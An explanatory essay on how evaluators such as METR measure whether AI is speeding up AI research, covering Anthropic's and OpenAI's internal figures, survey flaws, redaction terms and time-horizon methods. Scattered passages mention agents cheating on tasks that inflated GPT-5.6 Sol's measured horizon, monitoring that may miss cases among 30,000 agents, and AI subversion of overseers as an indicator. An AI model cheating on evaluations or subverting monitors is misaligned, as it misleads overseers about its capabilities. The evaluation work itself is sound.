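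Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress, which an uplift of 2 in researchers' speed would not necessarily reach. If 40% of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, doubling the speed of the researchers' work makes the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast.

### Signs in the wider world

If AI is speeding up research a great deal, other people should eventually see more discoveries. An evaluator can search public records for such an increase, as METR did in August 2026, without recruiting volunteers or guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. This method also counts finished results, so it already includes the effect of any bottlenecks.

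An evaluator who counts discoveries has to compare the total with the number that would have appeared without AI, projected from earlier years. This projection is hard to make when other things change. Security researchers may report more flaws because more of them are looking, and mathematicians may have left a list of problems alone until AI companies took an interest in it. Counting also gives every discovery the same weight, regardless of its importance. In the nanoGPT speedrun, for example, the invention of the optimiser Muon and a software upgrade each count as one record.

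Small counts also make a speedup hard to detect. If a field normally produces 20 notable results a year, and they arrive independently of one another, chance alone will typically move the yearly total by four or five. A rise to 25 would therefore be weak evidence of a speedup, even though it would be a 25% acceleration if it were real. Public records contain little about AI companies' own algorithms, which the companies often keep secret, so discovery could speed up inside a company for some time without showing up in those records.

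AI research differs from other fields in that its results can speed up the research itself. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed the economics of this feedback loop and a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

The basic condition is easy to state. Suppose each generation of models makes research *u* times faster than the generation before it did, but the next generation takes *h* times as much research to build, because the easier improvements have already been made. Then

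time for the next generation = time for the last one × h / u.

If *u* is larger than *h*, each generation arrives sooner than the last, as long as both numbers stay the same. Suppose one generation took 12 months and *h* is 1.5. If *u* is 1.8, the next three generations take 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months. If *u* is 1.2, they take 15, 19 and 23 months, even though AI is still speeding up research. Evidence that AI makes researchers faster is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

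Repeated trials of old models against new ones could help to estimate *u*. METR's pilot produced such a measurement, 1.8, but for one well-defined task. If such work made up half of AI research and the rest went no faster, the bottleneck formula would reduce 1.8 to about 1.3. An evaluator might estimate *h* from a period before AI gave much help. If a company had to increase its research effort by half with each generation of models to keep releasing them at the same intervals, *h* was about 1.5. The effort would have to include computing power as well as staff, and outsiders can't see most of either.

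## What do the companies' own measures show, and what could outsiders check?

The companies' own records contain much of what outside evaluators can't see. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures from those records on how much research work their agents do.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI development work into six levels, from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Claude led under 1% of the measured work in February and 26% in August. It had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work, but it hadn't reached AL5 in any area.

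Whoever writes the high-level prompt has already decided what is worth doing, so Claude could lead every task at Anthropic without choosing any of them. The share of work Claude leads also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. If Claude leads ten half-hour bug fixes and a person leads one 95-hour study, Claude has led 91% of the tasks but only 5% of the hours.

Anthropic used its own models to assign the levels, and acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. If 18% of tasks were truly at AL4 and the rater wrongly put one in ten of the others there, the reported share would be about 26%. But the same error rate in February would have produced a share of at least 10%, and the reported figure was below 1%. A constant error rate therefore can't explain the rise. Rater error could explain it only if errors had become more common, which is possible if many more tasks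 now fall just short of AL4.

An outsider with access to the logs could test this by drawing tasks at random from both months, hiding the dates, and having experienced engineers assign the levels again. With 400 tasks from August, sampling error would usually be no more than about four percentage points, which is small enough to confirm or refute most of the increase.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates the trend to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was, but Anthropic's researchers presumably gave Claude the easiest tasks first.

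### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September. By this it means a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the published evidence is about how heavily OpenAI's staff use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one that people worked, whereas before June they ran for less total time than people worked. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power has also grown a lot. Fewer colleagues came to some teams' office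 hours for help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

These figures show that researchers find agents useful, but not that an agent can do an intern's job. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours adds three agent-workdays to the total, even if the agents produce nothing worth keeping.

OpenAI's data on success bear more directly on the claim. An AI classifier sorted the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long each would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

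This doesn't contradict OpenAI's definition, because an intern works under direction. But it leaves the size of the achievement unclear, since a simple count of interventions doesn't distinguish a reminder of where a file is from a correction that rescued the whole experiment. Four to eight hours is also well short of a few days, and people would probably have to step in more often on longer tasks.

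OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable for a success rate, but it probably removes much of the research that has no answer key. Running a training script shows whether an agent fixed it, but if the agent concludes that an idea isn't worth pursuing, nobody may find out whether it was right. The researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and presumably held back some that they expected the agents to fail.

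OpenAI divided the agents' output among six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which may understate planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while a data pipeline can take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says that people continue to set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

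OpenAI presents all these measurements as preliminary and expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind them. None of the four outside assessments it agreed to in November covers the intern claim. An evaluator could test that claim by taking a random sample of multi-day tasks, including those with uncertain outcomes, and asking specialists to read the logs and judge the result and what human help contributed to it.

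### Sixteen answers to one question

Besides publishing figures, Anthropic has let METR review the arguments it bases on them. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, automating research and development. Its main reason was that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* in May.

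Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools, Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4").

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have chosen it whether they each put the chance at 45%, which is an alarming risk, or at 1%, which is a small one, and Anthropic couldn't have told the difference. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

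Even so, five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

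METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Still, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so correcting their mistakes could only lower the estimated risk. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, in the opposite direction, but nobody asked them.

The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. The survey began by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs in deciding whether the model required ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy. The table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems and the small sample minor. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, as its trials with software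 developers had shown. It was especially concerned about their ability to judge what a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning that the absence of full automation was enough to keep the risk low. Progress could become much faster even if people still chose the direction, with AI doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results. If this work takes up 80% of a project's time and AI does it ten times faster, the bottleneck formula gives a speedup of 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times, even though the AI system couldn't replace a single researcher outright.

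METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research in the months it had been publicly available. Anthropic's private correspondence, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also helped persuade METR. If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion.

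Months of public use can't reassure anyone about a model that is new or available only to the company. When METR published its review, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. METR therefore recommended that Anthropic also report earlier signs of faster progress, such as changes in the efficiency of its algorithms or in its spending on different research inputs.

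The review led to changes. METR shared its draft criticisms with Anthropic in March and finished two versions in April. One assessed the original report, and the other allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The second version drops the complaint about the missing answer.

### From "not yet" to "about twice"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had also reached their limits. Claude was now writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice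 as fast.

By August, Anthropic was estimating the acceleration that METR had said was missing from the February argument. In its review of 5 November, METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models that existed on 15 July were low, but disputed whether those models were still below Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of the August report, which was worded less confidently than the public one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Publicly, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than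 "less than two".

The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's estimate. But readers couldn't have guessed from it how close the estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the threshold might have been crossed. An outside reviewer who sees only the public version can check whether the argument is sound, but not whether it leaves out how uncertain the company is.

METR's companion assessment shows how hard it is to tell whether AI progress has become twice as fast. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The Indian Express reports that scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

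The estimate also depends on which models the evaluator can access. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the document that accompanied its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider working only from public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

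This approach partly avoids the need for an answer key, because the evaluator measures how much better the resulting models are instead of judging whether each research project was good. But the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that it could exaggerate the real improvement. METR also compared the recent pace with the pace between 2023 and 2025, which may have been unusually slow. Research that doesn't raise benchmark scores, including much alignment research, hardly counts.

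METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If this means 80% of the extra pace, a company moving at twice its old pace would still move at 1.2 times that pace without the recent contribution from AI, so that contribution would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). The total effect of AI could be larger, because Anthropic was already using some AI during the earlier period. A company could therefore be twice as fast as before without being twice as fast as it would be without AI, or the reverse.

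Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain that users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. The higher figures could still be consistent with the lower ones. If AI made half of a project's work 12 times faster and the rest no faster, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

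METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, which gives the assessment some credibility. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that team members still disagreed on some points. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and ETV Bharat reprints his promise that Anthropic will soon publish its own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

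### What could Anthropic keep out of METR's reports?

For the May review, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished supplement to the risk report that contained the survey questions, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of progress. The team could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. In return, METR had signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic read METR's text before publication and remove sensitive information. METR could tell readers if Anthropic removed anything.

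Anthropic could also veto the whole review, because METR and the company were still trying out the process. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Even an unused veto can distort the record, since reviewers who fear losing months of work may soften their criticism. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review had never appeared.

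These terms still applied in October to a review of another section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers had begun before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected later work to have different terms.

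By November, the terms METR described had changed. They let Anthropic redact non-public information, but METR mentions no general veto. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

| METR's assessment | What METR could see | What a company could do before publication | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
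| Pilot with four companies, spring 2026 | Internal models with their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose | Nothing further that mattered to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Unpublished supplement and correspondence | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Redact or veto | Nothing |
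| Pace of research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The companies in the spring pilot had no editorial control, according to METR's own summary, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could use in the public report.

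Readers learned the least about the evidence in November, even though METR had seen more of it and no longer described a veto. This is largely because a study of what speeds up research contains more trade secrets than a critique of a staff survey. An evaluator negotiating access to this kind of research should therefore expect redactions to matter more than the veto, and try to agree beforehand on which results it can publish.

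After submitting a report of about 100 pages, METR tried to show readers what was missing by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had withheld a small amount of relevant data as too sensitive, and that the interviews had excluded some topics.

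METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. thezvi suggests the US Congress should see the full report. Anthropic could also show it to a second evaluator, who would publish only whether they agreed with METR and how confident they were. Publishing this would reveal almost nothing about how to speed up AI research.

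### Which indicators could an outsider check?

METR had to draw its evidence from what Anthropic recorded. In their March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose indicators that companies could track regularly, and work that governments and outside organisations could do. The table lists several of them, with the access an outsider would probably need.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | What an outsider would need |
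|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Whether the system could do the work | Access to the model |
| Trials of people with and without AI | Whether it helps people | Access to the model, and participants |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company still depends on people | Public sources for a rough estimate, staff records for an exact one |
| Distribution of computing power | Which kinds of work get resources | Public sources for a rough estimate, usage records for an exact one |
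| Capital's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | The company's accounts |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do | Time-tracking data from staff |
| Staff surveys | How much people think AI helps | Permission to survey staff |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether people have handed over important choices | Decision records and interviews |
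| Lists of what AI systems may do | How much freedom they have | Internal permissions |
| Incidents of AI subversion | Whether AI systems work against their overseers | Security and monitoring records |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many errors people missed | Old projects and their later history |

Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders start with the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power, which they can estimate from public sources. Neither measure shows much about automation on its own. A company might hire more researchers because agents make each one more valuable, so a growing staff doesn't rule out rapid automation.

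Capital's share of spending has a similar weakness. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $8 billion on computers, for a capital share of 80%. If it spends another $4 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to about 86%, although people do the same work as before. The evaluator would at least have to separate spending on running research agents from spending on training new models.

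Figures on computing power can mislead too. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra for security reasons, and the following week the number of GPUs allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. To judge how much research had slowed, an outsider would need the company's total as well as the figure for Astra-class models.

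Chan and colleagues recommend combining several indicators so that each can compensate for the weaknesses of others. They would be especially worried if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Outside organisations could supply time-tracking software and write the surveys. An outsider running Anthropic's February survey could have avoided most of METR's objections by offering finer answer options, using neutral wording and recording the first replies.

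Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that the company's monitoring systems referred about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. The number of referrals doesn't show how many cases the systems should have referred but missed. An outsider could estimate that by reading a random sample of the unflagged records.

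The most useful indicator for research without an answer key may be the review of past oversight, which Chan and colleagues expect to require the most effort from companies. An evaluator could choose 50 projects at random from those Anthropic rated as led by Claude in August, then find out a year later which results other teams had used, corrected or abandoned. Human-led projects of the same age and kind would provide a comparison. Anthropic's staff would already have done much of the judging in the course of their work, but the evaluator would need the right to choose the projects and follow them to the end.

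## How could results be compared between companies and over time?

Even a complete review of Anthropic's old projects wouldn't show whether its agents do better research than OpenAI's, or than its own agents did two years earlier. Suppose expert judges accept three of ten papers by one company's agent this year, and five of ten by another company's agent next year. The later agent may be better, or it may have had easier questions or more lenient judges.

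To compare two results, an evaluator has to keep the test conditions the same or measure how much each change affected the result.

| Condition | How a change could mislead |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Easier questions make an agent look better |
| Budget | An agent with more money, time or computing power can try more experiments |
| Scaffold | Better software can raise the score of the same model |
| Human help | A person's idea can count as the agent's |
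| Graders | A lenient panel raises every grade |
| Standard of good research | A result that was new in 2026 may be routine by 2028 |

The evaluator also has to treat cheating the same way every time, because changing only how cheating was counted raised METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to over 270 hours.

### A scale made of human hours

The main common scale so far is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. An agent then tries each task several times, and METR marks each attempt pass or fail.

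Agents usually pass short tasks and fail long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the agent's predicted chance of passing a task that takes people time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the predicted chance is 80% for one-hour tasks and 20% for 16-hour tasks.

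Human hours are a convenient unit because evaluators can time people on any task that people can finish. In principle, this would let an evaluator compare two agents that had never attempted the same task. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

The figure refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do. The figure also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

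### Too few long tasks

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The version of its task suite released in January (METR, 2026) has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

The estimates are rough. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that about 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take 4 to 64 hours. The longest tasks on the list are also more likely to be overestimates, because some are there only because their length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

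With so few hard tasks, the fitted curve for a strong model depends heavily on results far from the 50% point. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the change raised its success rate. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. METR also tried leaving out its public tasks, which reduced the horizon to just over seven hours.

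In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

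More long tasks will help measure time horizons for software work, but they won't by themselves produce a time horizon for research, because the method needs a typical human completion time and a clear pass mark for each task.

### Why research doesn't fit the scale

The time research takes varies widely. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun, who estimated that six of their records had taken between five and 40 hours each. One had spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning how the contest worked, and about ten minutes on the latest. Both said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

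METR's method measures a task's length using only the times of people who succeed. This leaves out little when nearly everyone finishes the task. But if ten teams attempt an open research question and only one answers it, after a month, recording it as a one-month task would badly understate its difficulty.

It's also unclear whose time to measure. METR uses self-contained tasks and describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. The personas paper was written by researchers who had worked on its subject for months, and a capable newcomer might have needed much longer to reach the same result.

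An agent's horizon would also change with the pass mark, even if its papers stayed the same. Suppose a team would need one month to write a paper that reviewers grade 4 out of 6, but a year to write one that they grade 5. The same research question is then a one-month task if the pass mark is 4 and a one-year task if it is 5.

Horizons on real work may also grow at a different rate than horizons on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real tasks the company's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This is a good reason not to apply benchmark horizons to a company's research. But the real tasks weren't a fixed set. If staff give agents messier work as the agents improve, progress will look slower than it is.

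### When do people become better value?

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that replaces the pass mark with a continuous score and counts money instead of hours. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. If *s*ₐ(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and *s*ₕ(*x*) is the human score for the same money, then

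expenditure horizon = the largest *x* for which *s*ₐ(*x*) ≥ *s*ₕ(*x*).

The agent is better value than people below that budget, or at least just below it, and people are better value above it. The definition assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do, which METR thinks describes current agents well.

METR illustrated the measure with the nanoGPT speedrun. The interviews, and an AI judge's estimates of how long other contributions had taken, suggested that people need about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents for up to five days each, spending up to $10,000 on model calls and computing power, and re-ran the agents' programs to remove lucky results.

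Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300. The agent gained about 1.3% for that money, the same as people would have gained at $2,500 per 1%. With $10,000, people would have gained 4%, while the agent finished at roughly 1.5%.

The result depends heavily on the human estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
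| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR points out that the models rank in roughly the same order in all three cases, and argues that any reasonable yardstick is useful for comparing them. That is fair when comparing agents on one problem, but comparing across problems is riskier because a tenfold error in the human cost can change a horizon by a factor of 120.

The speedrun suits this method unusually well, partly because former contestants could say roughly how long their work had taken. For an open research question, there is usually only one human paper to compare against, with a single grade, and its authors may not know how long the work took.

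### What would other measures need?

In a companion note, METR (2026) sets out the options for measuring an agent's ability when its score depends on how much it spends, but deliberately doesn't recommend one. All of them are harder to use when the score is an expert's grade.

| Measure | What it reports | What an open research question lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | How well the agent does for, say, $3,000 | A score that another panel would reproduce |
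| Score at the plateau | How well it does once more money barely helps | Enough graded papers to show where quality levels off |
| Cost of a fixed score | What it spends to reach a chosen score | A way to notice when it has reached that score |
| Returns to spending | How much each increase in the budget adds | Grades whose steps are equally large |
| Score adjusted for cost | How good the result is after allowing for its price | An agreed value for a better paper |
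| Time horizon | The human length of tasks it passes half the time | A clear pass and a typical human time |
| Continuous time horizon | How long people would need to match its score | Human grades after many different amounts of work |
| Expenditure horizon | The budget at which people catch up | Grades for people and agents at many budgets |
| Saving compared with people | The most money it saves before people become the better choice | The same grades at many budgets |
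| Relative cost | The human cost of a given score divided by the agent's | Human and agent papers of equal quality, with known costs |

The continuous time horizon looks attractive for research because it doesn't need a pass mark, but it does need accurate grades. Suppose people working on a question typically earn a grade of 2 after one week, 3 after three weeks and 4 after ten. An agent whose paper earns a 3 has then done three weeks' worth of human work. A single reviewer can easily be a grade too high or too low, which would change the result to ten weeks or one. To get a usable answer, an evaluator would need several judges per paper, as well as enough human papers to establish what grade people typically earn after each length of time.

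Plotting an agent's progress against its spending is also harder without automatic scores. In the speedruns, METR could measure progress at any point by re-running the programs the agent had written by then. For research, experts would have to read a draft from each point, and a mid-project draft may be poor only because the agent planned to write it up later. METR therefore recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, since anyone would plan a one-day project differently from a one-week project.

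The score at a fixed budget requires the least work from the evaluator, who needs no human curve and only one grade per paper, averaged over several judges if necessary. But the result depends on the budget someone chose.

### Equal money or equal time?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how the token budget affects agents' performance on hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Two evaluators testing the same models on the same tasks could therefore disagree about both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving if they set different token limits.

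Larger budgets may help less in open research. AISI found the largest gains where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. On a test of health advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In the CRUX experiment, the Opus 4.8 agents left most of their money unspent. An evaluator should still try a few budgets, because later agents may make better use of the money.

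Whether agents are given equal money or equal time can decide which company looks better. Suppose one company's agent costs $100 an hour to run and another's costs $25. With $3,000 each, the first can work for 30 hours and the second for 120. With 48 hours each, the first costs $4,800 and the second $1,200. If both improve steadily with more work, the cheaper agent will compare better when the budgets are equal than when the hours are.

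METR prefers money as the measure, because a company choosing between staff and agents has to compare what they cost. Time matters more for questions about the pace of research, since a company in a hurry may pay four times as much for faster results. The evaluator can report both, as long as the cost includes experiments. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a limit on model calls alone would have left most of the spending uncontrolled.

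Token prices also change. If they halve in a year, the same $3,000 buys twice as many tokens, and an old model may get better results without being changed. Running last year's model again at this year's prices would show how much of the improvement came from cheaper tokens and how much from the new model.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that higher spending per task is not the only reason horizons have grown. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the cost of human labor, and that this share hasn't risen. The estimate uses the cost of successful runs, so if failed runs cost as much, each success at a 50% pass rate would cost about 6% of the human cost. These figures are for software tasks, though, and open research questions would add the cost of experts to judge which runs succeeded.

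### One scaffold for everyone?

Using the same scaffold for every model seems the fairest way to compare them. According to *METR Time Horizons* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, most models used to run in the same METR scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 models. METR now chooses a scaffold for each new model after trials on a small set of practice tasks, and its options include the companies' own products, Claude Code and Codex.

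METR's move to new testing software in January shows that even a common scaffold can favor some models over others. On the same tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, so Sonnet's horizon went from 1.3 times o3's to 2.1 times. Chance may explain some of this, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software. On METR's new tasks, each of the three models it tested with both versions had nearly the same horizon with either.

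A test of what a company's agents can do should use the company's own scaffold, including internal tools if the evaluator can get them. A common scaffold is better for comparing models under the same conditions. Testing with both takes twice the budget, but if a company leads only with its own scaffold, readers learn that its advantage comes at least partly from that scaffold or from training the model to use it.

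To compare results over time, the evaluator can run an old model in each new scaffold. If the old model's grade rises by half a point, about half a point of the new model's improvement may also be due to the scaffold. METR ran five models with both its old and its new software for this reason.

### Frozen tasks leak, fresh tasks differ

The simplest way to compare this year's agents with next year's is to give them the same tasks, but the tasks may leak into training data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that almost two-thirds of the tasks METR took from HCAST, one of its main sources, carry some risk of leaking, and that solutions to about a third could be in training data. METR gives a lower count for its current suite, in which it has published solutions to 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks.

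METR tested whether the public tasks affected its results by leaving them out. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's dropped by a lot, almost entirely because of five public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the model is simply good at that kind of work. So there is little sign that leaks have distorted the overall results, but outsiders can't verify what a company trained on.

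A developer can also prepare for a test without seeing its answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the time horizons of the best models of 2025 fell, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its model on those topics could raise the model's time horizon considerably, perhaps without meaning to.

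Frozen tasks also wear out. Once agents pass nearly all of them, they can't distinguish a good agent from a better one.

Fresh tasks avoid these problems, but nobody knows in advance whether they are as hard as the old ones. For example, in its January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, then retested 14 models. The horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Neither model had changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon went from about 16 times as long as the GPT-4 version's to about 59 times as long.

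No single correction would have converted the old figures into the new ones, because the estimated pace of progress also changed. Horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. An evaluator of research could reduce this problem by using the same selection rule every year, such as drawing questions at random from all the unpublished papers that volunteers offer in a given field.

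METR could measure the change only because it ran old models on the new tasks. It did so for only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. An evaluator who wants to compare agents over several years therefore needs models that will remain available. Even if open-weight models aren't the best, they are the safest choice because anyone can download and keep them.

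### Linking one panel's grades to another's

Research tests need a second link between results, because the graders change as well as the questions. An evaluator can create this link by having each new panel regrade a set of old papers, called anchor papers.

Suppose a panel in 2026 gives 20 papers an average grade of 3.0. In 2028, a new panel reads the same papers without seeing the old grades and gives them an average of 3.4. The new panel also gives a new model's papers an average of 4.2. The evaluator can put this on the old scale by subtracting the difference between the panels:

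4.2 − (3.4 − 3.0) = 3.8.

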